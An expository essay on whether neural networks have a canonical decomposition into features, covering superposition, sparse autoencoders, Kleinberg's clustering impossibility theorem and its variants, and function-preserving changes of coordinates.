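# Is There a Canonical Decomposition of a Neural Network into Features?

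## What a canonical decomposition would be

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computation of trained neural networks to explain their behaviour. Engineers design the training procedure, but they don't write the resulting algorithm, which is encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights set during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of recovering this algorithm into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. Most researchers take the parts to be features, roughly the properties of the input that the network computes, and circuits, the routes by which some parts of the network act on others. The later steps depend on the first. If a network can be decomposed in many equally good ways, two careful analysts can describe it in different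 concepts without either being wrong.

### Layers, activations and neurons

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest networks, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. This function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network's activation at a layer is the list of d numbers it computes there for one input, which we can picture as an arrow in d-dimensional space. A neuron is a single entry of this list, at a point in the network where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately.

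Most current language models are transformers, whose layers add to a running total called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream after any layer as the sum of the initial encoding of the text and everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far. That sum is already a decomposition, meaning a set of parts together with a rule for combining them, but its parts are too big to explain much. Sharkey and colleagues report that whole layers are too coarse a unit and that single attention heads perform several unrelated functions.

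Neurons are smaller, and some, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, have a plain meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

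### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose one number h has to carry two features, with values x₁ and x₂ that are zero most of the time and positive otherwise. The network can set h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is present, the sign of h shows which, and ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover the two values exactly. The scheme fails only when both features are present, which happens less often the rarer they are. The nonlinearity is essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that with two features in one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while the share a ReLU decoder misses approaches zero as the features become sparser.

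Trained networks find such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a vector of artificial features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In one case, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When they were sparse, it stored all five along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up traces of its neighbours.

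*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed to store m possible features when at most k of them are present in any one input. If any algorithm can be used to read the features from the activation, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If each feature must be read with a single weighted sum, the number rises to roughly k² log m. In both cases, the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

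In the toy models, the experimenters know the features because they put them there. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

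### Features as directions, and the sparse autoencoder

Most attempts to get past the neurons start from the linear representation hypothesis, on which features correspond to directions in activation space. In the notation of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the activation f(x) for an input x is

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M = Az(x).

Each aᵢ is a direction, and zᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the entries for tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory would be positive, and the entry for algebraic geometry would be zero. The matrix A is a dictionary, its columns are atoms, and z(x) is a sparse code if only a few of its entries are nonzero. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but only the step from features to activation is linear.

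Because M is much larger than d, many different vectors z give the same activation. But if z is sparse, with at most K nonzero entries, and the atoms do not overlap too much, then only one such z fits, and in principle one can recover it from f(x). This assumes that the dictionary is known, which is not the case in a trained network.

Under the strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts have linear representations, while under the weak version only some do. Barez and colleagues cite the success of simple linear readouts and of interventions along single directions as support for the weak version, but they also list representations that don't fit a single direction.

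A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns a dictionary and a way of computing the codes together. It maps an activation to a longer vector and back:

ẑ(x) = ReLU(W_enc f(x) + b_enc)

f̂(x) = W_dec ẑ(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise the average over many inputs of

‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖² + λ‖ẑ(x)‖₁.

The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The other term sums the entries of the code to discourage using many atoms, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count provides no useful gradient for training. The columns of W_dec are the learned atoms, usually held at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms, without making the codes any sparser.

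Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. One SAE unit responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched the unit, whose atom had sizeable weights on 27 neurons.

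### What counts as a feature, and what a circuit is

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads, MLP blocks or features, and its edges carry information between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across a dataset, while others trace how features combine to produce the answer to one prompt.

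The word "feature" is less settled. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find it applied to individual neurons, linear directions, the dictionary elements of an SAE and the nodes of a circuit. These are different objects. The architecture supplies the neurons, a direction usually comes from examples an analyst has labelled, and a dictionary element depends on the SAE's training. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, a component inside the model, from the content, a property of the input such as positive sentiment. Garg and colleagues define a feature purely as content, a function of the text that exists whether or not any model computes it. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and committed to none.

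Here a feature is a property of the input that the network is said to compute or represent, and a direction is the usual model of how it does so. The distinction matters for uniqueness because two analysts might agree on the properties but disagree on the directions, or the reverse.

### Three cases from mathematics

A decomposition is canonical if a rule produces it from the network, or from the network and its data, without any choices by the analyst. Two decompositions count as the same if they differ only in the order of their features or in scaling, such as doubling an atom and halving its coefficient. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses the word more strictly, for units that are unique, complete and indivisible. It helps to treat uniqueness separately, because a rule can produce a unique decomposition whose units are incomplete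 or divisible.

Writing an arbitrary choice into the rule doesn't make it less arbitrary. An SAE starts training from random weights, so always using random seed 0 would make its output repeatable, but seed 1 would be just as good a choice.

Prime factorization of whole numbers is the ideal case of a canonical decomposition. For example, 360 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5, and no other collection of primes multiplies to 360. This uniqueness depends on both the parts and the rule for combining them. If we add primes instead of multiplying them, the decomposition is no longer unique, since 10 is both 3 + 7 and 5 + 5.

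A vector space is the opposite case, because nothing in it favours one basis over another. The vector (3, 1) is three steps along (1, 0) plus one along (0, 1), but it is also two along (1, 1) plus one along (1, −1). The coefficients are fixed only once a basis is chosen. Much of a network is similar. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible matrix to a model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, and undo it in the weights that are applied to them, without changing the model's behaviour. Any preferred directions in the embedding space must therefore come from something else, such as the data or a sparsity requirement.

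Symmetric matrices fall in between. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of 3, leaves vectors along (1, −1) unchanged, and turns vectors in all other directions. These two eigenvector lines are unique because their stretching factors, the eigenvalues, differ. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) doubles every vector, so any pair of perpendicular lines serves equally well. When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the lines are unique, but a small change to the matrix can turn them a lot. For example, changing the top-left 2 to 2.001 makes the eigenvector lines the coordinate axes, while changing both zeros to 0.001 instead makes them the diagonals, 45 degrees away.

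### Four separate questions

Discussions of whether SAEs find the "true" features often treat four questions as one: whether a decomposition of the desired kind exists, whether it is unique, whether a procedure finds it reliably, and whether it is the one the model uses.

Without further conditions, a decomposition trivially exists. A dictionary with one atom for every activation in the dataset rebuilds each activation perfectly with a single nonzero coefficient, but it explains nothing. Existence becomes a serious question when we require a dictionary of moderate size to rebuild the activations accurately from a few atoms at a time. A uniqueness theorem does not prove that such a dictionary exists. Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries and say explicitly that it does not show that their atomic features exist.

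An interpretable dictionary is not necessarily unique, because many different dictionaries might consist of interpretable units. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretable units in an SAE imply neither uniqueness nor identifiability. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to relabelling.

Reliability is a property of the procedure used to find a dictionary. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, and an SAE only approximates the solution. Training may therefore miss a dictionary that is uniquely best. Conversely, a deterministic algorithm returns the same dictionary every time, even if many others fit equally well.

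Whether the model uses a decomposition is a causal question. Joshi and colleagues describe BERT, an early language model. A linear readout of its activations identified parts of speech with over 97% accuracy, yet when other researchers removed the information that such readouts rely on, the model's predictions barely got worse, so the model seems to have made little use of it. Bricken and colleagues worried that powerful dictionary-learning algorithms might extract features that the network itself cannot access, which was one reason they preferred the weaker SAE. They also tested for use directly by setting the Arabic-script unit to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the direction matters to the output, but it does not rule out other directions that would pass the same test. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about a direction that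 controls whether a model refuses requests.

### Why uniqueness is not enough

A decomposition can be canonical without being easy to interpret. Listing the neurons is a fixed rule that gives everyone the same answer, and for some kinds of network, theorems show that the neurons can be recovered from input-output behaviour alone. The network also computes with its neurons. But a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts.

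Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, is a less trivial example of the same point. It returns the lines spanned by the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, which are unique for given data whenever the eigenvalues all differ. But it returns at most d directions, so it cannot separate the features if the network has stored more than d of them in superposition.

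A canonical decomposition must therefore be both unique and explanatory. For a decomposition to explain a layer, Bricken and colleagues require that a person can describe when each feature is active, describe its effect on later layers in a way that agrees with the first description, and use the features to account for a significant part of what the layer does. These criteria are all matters of degree, and they depend on what a person can describe, even though the definition was meant not to depend on an observer.

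For a time, SAEs looked likely to meet this demand. According to Leask and colleagues, researchers first hoped that neurons and attention heads would be the canonical units, and turned to SAEs when those proved polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary were unlimited in size. Smaller dictionaries would then give coarser summaries of the same set, so the choice of size would affect only the level of detail. A comparison of two transformers trained from different random seeds gave this idea some support. The typical SAE unit from one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, against 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Leask and colleagues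 have since argued from experiments that SAE units are neither complete nor indivisible.

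## Kleinberg's impossibility theorem for clustering

Clustering means sorting objects into groups so that similar objects share a group, as when a biologist groups specimens by their measurements. Clustering is simpler than decomposing an activation into features, because each object goes into exactly one group, but it raises the same question of whether a fixed rule can find the right parts from the data alone. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, listed three properties that seem reasonable to ask of such a rule and proved that no rule has all three.

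### The three axioms

A distance function d on a set of n ≥ 2 points assigns a number d(i, j) to each pair of points. The number is zero if i and j are the same point and positive otherwise, and d(i, j) = d(j, i). A partition divides the points into clusters so that each point belongs to exactly one. A clustering function f takes any distance function d on the points and returns a partition f(d). The distances are its only input, so it is not given the number of clusters.

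Kleinberg's axioms are conditions on f:

- Scale-Invariance: f(αd) = f(d) for every distance function d and every number α > 0. Measuring in feet instead of metres does not change the clusters.
- Richness: for every partition Γ of the points, some distance function d gives f(d) = Γ. No grouping is off limits in advance.
- Consistency: suppose f(d) = Γ, and d′ is another distance function with d′(i, j) ≤ d(i, j) for points in the same cluster of Γ and d′(i, j) ≥ d(i, j) for points in different clusters. Then f(d′) = Γ too.

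The idea behind Consistency is that tightening each cluster and moving the clusters farther apart only strengthens the case for Γ, so the clustering function should still return Γ. The axiom is unrelated to statistical consistency, in which an estimate approaches the true value as the data grow.

### A contradiction on three points

Suppose some f satisfies all three axioms on the points 1, 2 and 3. We write the distances in the order d(1, 2), d(1, 3), d(2, 3). By Richness, some distances make f return {1, 2}, {3}, and we can suppose that (1, 5, 5) does. Other distances make f return the three singletons {1}, {2}, {3}, and we can suppose that the largest of these distances is 10. When every point is its own cluster, every distance is between clusters, so Consistency lets us raise all the distances without changing the output. Any distances of at least 10 therefore give three singletons.

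Multiplying (1, 5, 5) by 10 gives (10, 50, 50). By Scale-Invariance, f still returns {1, 2}, {3}. But all three distances are at least 10, so f must also return three singletons. It cannot return both, so no such f exists.

The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because any distances that give {1, 2}, {3} can be multiplied by a constant large enough that they all exceed the distances that gave the singletons. The same argument works for any set of two or more points, with any partition other than the singletons in place of {1, 2}, {3}. It also works if we allow only distances that obey the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, because multiplying all the distances by a constant preserves that property.

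### Why no output can refine another

The contradiction above relies on the partition into singletons, which is hardly a clustering, but Kleinberg proved a stronger result that gives a contradiction even without it. One partition refines another if we can get it by splitting the other's clusters. For example, {1, 2}, {3, 4} refines {1, 2, 3, 4}. An antichain is a collection of partitions in which none refines another. If f satisfies Scale-Invariance and Consistency, the partitions it can return form an antichain.

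The first step of the proof is to find distances that force a given output. Suppose f(d) = Γ. Choose a number a no larger than any distance within a cluster of Γ, and a number b that is larger than a and at least as large as any distance between clusters. Now take any distance function with distances of at most a within the clusters and at least b between them. Compared with d, its distances within clusters are no larger and its distances between clusters are no smaller, so by Consistency f returns Γ for it too.

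Suppose f can return both the two pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and the single cluster {1, 2, 3, 4}. Let f return the two pairs whenever the distances within each pair are at most 1 and the other distances are at least 10, and let it return the single cluster whenever all distances are at most 2. Set d(1, 2) = d(3, 4) = 0.1 and the four remaining distances to 2. Then f returns the single cluster. Multiplying every distance by 5 gives 0.5 within the pairs and 10 between them, so f now returns the two pairs, which violates Scale-Invariance. The general proof uses the same argument for any nested pair of partitions. It makes the distances within the finer clusters so small compared with the other distances that f must return the coarser partition at one scale and the finer partition at another.

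The partition into singletons refines every other partition, so the collection of all partitions is never an antichain, and the impossibility theorem follows. Kleinberg also showed that the antichain condition is the only restriction. Given any antichain of partitions, let f choose the member with the smallest sum of distances within clusters, breaking ties by a fixed order. This f is scale-invariant and can return every member. It satisfies Consistency because shrinking distances within the chosen partition's clusters and stretching distances between them lowers its sum at least as much as any other member's.

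### Any two of the axioms are compatible

Kleinberg used the single-linkage clustering method to show that each pair of axioms is compatible. The method starts with every point in its own cluster and joins pairs of points in order of increasing distance, merging their clusters. It needs a stopping rule, because otherwise all the points end up in one cluster. For four points on a line at positions 0, 1, 4 and 9, the merges happen at distances 1, 3 and 5.

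One stopping rule is to stop at k clusters. With k = 3, it returns {0, 1}, {4}, {9}. This rule satisfies Scale-Invariance and Consistency but not Richness, since it can return only partitions into three clusters. For points at 0, 1, 100 and 101, it splits one of the two obvious pairs.

Another rule joins only points at most a distance r apart. With r = 2, it gives the same three clusters for the original points. It satisfies Richness and Consistency but not Scale-Invariance. If we record the positions in smaller units, as 0, 10, 40 and 90, the rule returns four singletons.

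The remaining rule joins only points whose distance is at most a fraction α of the largest distance in the data. With α = 1/4, the cutoff is 2.25, and the clusters are again {0, 1}, {4}, {9}. Given at least three points, this rule satisfies Scale-Invariance and Richness but not Consistency. Moving the last point from 9 to 100 only increases distances between clusters, but it raises the cutoff to 25, so the point at 4 joins {0, 1}.

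All three rules agree on the original points, but each depends on a number (k, r or α) that the analyst chose. So does k-means, the most popular clustering method, which places k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Fixing k violates Richness, and *Clustering Redemption*, by Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, shows that k-means also violates Consistency, even on data with very well-separated clusters.

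### Should we want Scale-Invariance and Richness?

Scale-Invariance is a poor requirement when the unit of distance means something. Someone grouping houses into villages may know that houses 50 metres apart usually belong together and houses 5 kilometres apart do not, and a fixed cutoff makes good use of that knowledge. But the cutoff then comes from the analyst's knowledge of villages, not from the distances alone.

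Richness allows a clustering function to favour some partitions over others, as any method that learns from data must. The function can return a few large clusters for almost all distances and still satisfy Richness, as long as it outputs each partition for some distances, however contrived.

A more useful way to weaken Richness is to let the analyst supply the number of clusters k and require only that every partition into k clusters be possible. Zadeh and Ben-David showed in 2009 that the axioms are then compatible, as Arias-Castro and Coda (2024) describe in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering*. The antichain result explains why, since splitting a cluster increases the number of clusters, so no partition into k clusters refines another.

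The three axioms do not pick out a single method. With k = 2, single linkage divides the points 0, 1, 4 and 9 into {0, 1, 4} and {9}. Minimising the sum of distances within clusters instead gives {0, 1} and {4, 9}, with a sum of 6 against 8, and this method also satisfies the weakened axioms. Zadeh and Ben-David proved that with two further axioms, single linkage is the only possible method. Their theorem takes the number of clusters as given, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to determine that number from the data.

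### The case against Consistency

Most of the criticism falls on Consistency. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David draw a data set with six clear clusters and apply a change that the axiom permits, after which three clusters describe the data better. A similar example uses six pairs of points on a line. The pairs start at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the two points in each pair are 0.1 apart, so the pairs are the natural clusters. Moving the pairs so that they start at 0, 10, 2000, 2010, 4000 and 4010 shrinks no distance between pairs and leaves the distances within them unchanged. Consistency therefore requires a function that returned the six pairs as clusters to return them again, although the pairs now form three visible groups.

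Consistency also causes trouble when distances shrink. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts with a single cluster and contracts each half until the halves are much tighter than the whole. All the distances that shrink lie within the original cluster, so consistency forbids the function from reporting the two new subclusters.

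A defender of Consistency can reply that the original six pairs are still as good a clustering as before. Ackerman and Ben-David agree, and blame a stronger assumption, that no other partition can become better than the original. They propose applying the axioms to quality measures, which score a given partition of given data. Scale-Invariance then means that rescaling the distances doesn't change the score. Consistency means that shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them never worsens a partition's score. Richness means that every partition scores best for some distances, except the one that puts all points in one cluster and the one that puts each point in its own.

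These requirements are compatible. One measure that meets them, called weakest link, is the longest hop needed to travel between any two members of a cluster by way of other members, divided by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower values are better. Rescaling cancels out, and tightening and stretching cannot raise the ratio. In the example with six pairs, the six-cluster partition scores 0.1/9.9, or about 0.010, both before and after the move. The three-cluster partition improves from 1 to about 0.005 and becomes the best.

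Ackerman and Ben-David conclude that the impossibility is largely "an artifact of the specific formalism". This is true for judging clusterings but not for choosing one, because a rule that always picks the best-scoring partition is itself a clustering function. With four or more points, this function can return nested partitions, so by the antichain result it violates the original Consistency axiom. Several measures also satisfy the new axioms, and they may disagree on the best partition.

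Kleinberg also considered weaker forms of Consistency. One version lets tightening and stretching replace Γ by a refinement of Γ. The axioms still conflict, because the partition into singletons has no refinement other than itself, so the three-point contradiction remains. If we also stop requiring that partition as a possible output, the axioms become compatible. Single linkage satisfies them if it joins points at most c times as far apart as the closest pair in the data, for some fixed c of at least 1. The closest pair always shares a cluster, so tightening can only lower the cutoff, and clusters that were separate stay separate. If the output may become either finer or coarser, even full Richness is achievable.

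Cohen-Addad and colleagues still require the partition to stay the same, but only when the best number of clusters does. To find that number, they choose a cost function and compute OPTₖ, the lowest cost of any partition into k clusters. They then take the k from 2 to n − 1 that maximises OPTₖ₋₁/OPTₖ, the factor by which the lowest cost falls when going from k − 1 to k clusters. Single linkage satisfies the revised axioms when the cost is the total length of the links inside clusters. For the six pairs, the largest ratio is initially 17.5, at six clusters. After the move, the ratio at three clusters is about 67, so the revised axiom allows the partition to change from six clusters to three.

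The k-means method can also violate the revised axiom, but it satisfies the axiom if each point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own, and no cluster has more than 1.5 times as many points as another. This helps to explain why k-means works well in practice despite not satisfying all of Kleinberg's original axioms. But the number of clusters now depends on the cost function and on the ratio used to compare costs, and Cohen-Addad and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of this ratio method exist.

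### Returning a tree instead of a partition

The six pairs really do form six clusters at one scale and three at another. A hierarchical clustering can report both, because its output is a tree of nested clusters. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, proved that with this kind of output, suitable axioms pick out exactly one method. Their trees, called dendrograms, also record the height at which any two points first share a cluster. They impose three conditions:

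- Two points on their own, at distance δ, merge at height δ.
- No two points merge at a height below the smallest distance in the data.
- If a map from one data set to another increases no distance, it increases no merge height.

Only single linkage satisfies all three. To see why, we can map a two-point data set onto any two points x and y, where the points in the data set are also d(x, y) apart. The conditions then imply that x and y merge at or below the height d(x, y). In a tree, if x has merged with y and y with z by a certain height, then x has also merged with z by that height. The merge height of x and y is therefore at most the longest hop on any chain of points between them. The smallest of these bounds, over all chains, is the single-linkage height r.

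For the other direction, we glue together all points connected by a chain of hops each shorter than r. Gluing increases no distance, keeps x and y separate, and leaves the remaining points at least r apart. So x and y cannot merge below r either.

This is a true uniqueness theorem, but practitioners tend to avoid single linkage, the method it selects. Carlsson and Mémoli note that single linkage produces the same tree for a long row of points spaced 1 apart as for a compact set in which every two points are 1 apart. Many people would call only the compact set a cluster. The usual alternatives are more sensitive to density but are unstable. Under complete linkage, which compares clusters by their two most distant members, slightly moving one of three evenly spaced points can change a merge height from 1 to just above 2. Under single linkage, no merge height changes by more than the largest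 change in the distances.

Arias-Castro and Coda doubt that this result answers Kleinberg, because its axioms do not closely match his. For example, the condition on maps compares data sets of different sizes, which none of Kleinberg's axioms does. Kuroda and colleagues have since tested axioms closer to Kleinberg's, discarding the merge heights and keeping only the nested clusters. Their version of Richness requires that, for any partition, some choice of distances makes all its clusters appear in the tree. Their version of Consistency requires that if all the clusters of a partition appear in the tree, they still appear after we shrink distances within those clusters and increase distances between them. They keep Scale-Invariance and add that renaming the points must not affect the clustering.

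These axioms are compatible, but uncountably many methods satisfy them. Kuroda and colleagues apply four such methods to a five-point data set. The resulting trees contain three, two, one and zero clusters, not counting single points and the full set. No method is the most detailed, because some pairs of methods produce clusters that partly overlap and so could not belong to the same tree.

Every method that satisfies the axioms still finds all groups of points that are separated clearly enough from the rest. The test is whether the largest distance within the group, divided by the smallest distance from a member to an outsider, is below some threshold. The threshold depends on the method and can depend on the size of the group. All methods in a finite list therefore find any group whose ratio is below the lowest of their thresholds for groups of that size.

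A tree also postpones the choice of a single partition. The three stopping rules for single linkage cut the same tree at a chosen number of clusters, an absolute height, or a fraction of the largest distance. Kuroda and colleagues point out that Kleinberg's theorem applies again to any rule for choosing where to cut.

### Resolution and real clusters

Kleinberg's theorem shows that any rule for choosing one partition has a choice of resolution built in. A rule that obeys Scale-Invariance and Consistency can never return both a partition and a refinement of it, so its designer has chosen in advance which of the two it can return. A rule that gives up one of those axioms can return both, but when it switches between them depends on something like r, α or a cost function.

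The theorem is consistent with some data sets having real clusters. The axioms permit an answer for any one distance function, and the contradiction comes from comparing the outputs for different distance functions. For example, points at 0, 1, 1000 and 1001 form two clusters on any sensible view.

Real clusters can also be defined without reference to a clustering function. Arias-Castro and Coda treat the data as a sample from a population whose density is high where points are common. They begin with densities that are constant on each of finitely many regions. They require a cluster to be connected, to have surroundings of lower density, and not to split a connected region of constant density. Exactly one tree of such clusters contains all the others. For continuous densities, under mild conditions, their definition gives the tree that John Hartigan had proposed decades earlier. Its clusters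 are the connected pieces of the region where the density is at least λ, for every positive λ. An algorithm is then right if its output approaches this tree as the sample grows.

This makes the true clusters independent of the algorithm, but only after someone has decided what a cluster is. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that which clusters are true depends on the context and purpose of the clustering. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) likewise argues that even researchers who want to discover real groups, not just convenient ones, have to decide what would count as real. Under Arias-Castro and Coda's definition, a long curved band of constant density can be a single cluster even if its ends are farther from each other than from a neighbouring cluster. That suits an astronomer tracing a filament of galaxies, but not a retailer who wants every customer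 in a group to be alike.

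## Changes of coordinates that leave a network's function unchanged

Kleinberg's clustering functions take only the distances between points as input, whereas a rule for finding features usually takes activations, which are lists of numbers. One can often rewrite a network so that these numbers change but its outputs don't. If the features also change in some essential way, they partly reflect how the network is written rather than the network itself.

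### A change that the next layer undoes

Suppose a layer produces a hidden vector h, and the next step multiplies it by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹. The next step then computes WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, as before, so nothing downstream changes. This kind of rewriting is called a reparametrisation.

For example, suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles to each other. If their strengths are 4 and 5, then h = (4, 5), and with W = (2, 3) the output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. Let D have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Applying D changes the feature directions to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and changes h to (9, 5). The compensating weights WD⁻¹ are (2, 1), so the output is still 2 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 23.

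The strengths are still 4 and 5, because 4(1, 0) + 5(1, 1) = (9, 5). A sparse code therefore stays as sparse, and only the geometry changes. But the training objective of a sparse autoencoder depends on the geometry, since it measures errors by squared length and usually holds the atoms at length one. If D is a rotation, we can rotate the dictionary along with the activations and get the same loss. If D stretches some directions more than others, errors along those directions count for more, and a different dictionary may give the lowest loss.

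Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested such changes in a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. Cain transformed the hidden vectors, adjusted the final layer to compensate, and used cosine similarity to measure how alike the network's representations of pairs of inputs were. Every prediction stayed the same, but the similarities shifted by 0.13 on average. Cain also reports that about 28% of nearest neighbours changed. This is the share of entries that appear in only one of the two lists of ten neighbours, before and after, and is equivalent to replacing about 1.6 neighbours out of ten. In a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average shift was 0.05. The effect grew as the transformation stretched space more unevenly. When the largest stretching factor was 20 times the smallest, 37% of inputs had a new nearest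 neighbour. Pure rotations changed no similarities.

As a partial converse, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the final-layer activations of two models with the same behaviour differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift.

One response is to fix the geometry by convention, for example by whitening the activations, which transforms them to have the same variance in every direction. Whatever D we start from, the whitened activations agree up to a rotation, so the angles between them no longer depend on D. But we could instead measure the distance between two hidden vectors by how far apart W sends them, which doesn't depend on D either. Which vectors are close can therefore depend on which convention we choose.

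### Why a symmetric cloud has no preferred directions

Whitening determines the coordinates only up to a rotation. If the activations are spread equally in all directions, as in a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same variance along every line, rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged.

Suppose a rule uses only the cloud to choose a set S of feature directions, and suppose it is equivariant, meaning that if we rotate the activations, the directions it returns rotate with them. Rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged, so the rule must return the same S, and every rotation must therefore map S onto itself. In two or more dimensions, any direction can be rotated to any other, so S is either empty or contains every direction. The rule therefore cannot return a nonempty finite list of features.

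A real dataset is finite, so it is never perfectly symmetric. Principal component analysis will return definite directions for it, but they depend on chance variation in the sample, and a fresh sample from the same network will give different ones. A randomised procedure, such as training a sparse autoencoder, can also return a finite dictionary, but another seed can produce a different one that is equally good.

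The argument also applies when the cloud is symmetric only under rotations within some plane. An equivariant rule that returns a finite list of directions then cannot return any direction with a component in that plane.

Non-Gaussian data can remove the symmetry. If two features each occur often but rarely together, most activations lie along two lines, and a small rotation moves those lines. A rule that uses only the activations can then recover the two directions. Independent component analysis, an established statistical method, relies on such departures from a Gaussian distribution.

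### Measurements that change with the coordinates

The argument does not apply to a rule that is not equivariant, but such a rule's results can depend on the choice of coordinates. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied one such rule, parallel analysis, a method for choosing how many principal components of a set of activations to keep. It shuffles the values within each coordinate separately, which destroys correlations between coordinates. It then keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data typically produce.

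Suppose all the variance lies along the first coordinate. Shuffling leaves that variance unchanged, so the component's variance is no larger than it is in the shuffled data, and the method keeps nothing. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same data appear as two perfectly correlated coordinates. Shuffling now breaks the correlation and roughly halves the largest variance, so with enough data the method keeps one component.

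Karasan applied five rotations to each of five language models, with compensating changes to the weights that left the outputs the same. In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of texts, but typically by only 2 out of about 39. When Karasan used the components to classify whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question, the median rate of changed decisions was 26%. Rerunning the analysis with a new random seed and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. Scores based on inner products between activations, which rotations preserve, stayed the same to within rounding error and separated the two kinds of text about as well as the components did.

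A better shuffling method would not help, because Karasan proves that no procedure working from the activations alone can preserve the distribution of values in every coordinate, be equivariant under all rotations, and remove the correlations. Any direction can become a coordinate axis after a rotation, so an equivariant procedure that preserves the distribution along each axis must preserve it along every direction. Together, those distributions determine the joint distribution of the activations, including its correlations. A procedure can have any two of the three properties, as with Kleinberg's axioms.

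### Why neurons have a preferred basis

Cain inserted D after the hidden layer. To restore the original architecture, we would also have to build D into the weights before that layer, which the nonlinearity usually prevents.

ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0), so the next layer produces the same output for both. Suppose we first multiply them by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), which rotates vectors by 45 degrees and lengthens them. The two vectors become (2, 0) and (3, −1), and ReLU turns these into (2, 0) and (3, 0). No new weights in the next layer can map both of these to the original output for (1, 0), unless that output was zero.

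Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified which invertible matrices can pass through various nonlinearities. For ReLU, these matrices can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, and for the sigmoid they can only reorder them. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the allowed changes also combine reordering and rescaling.

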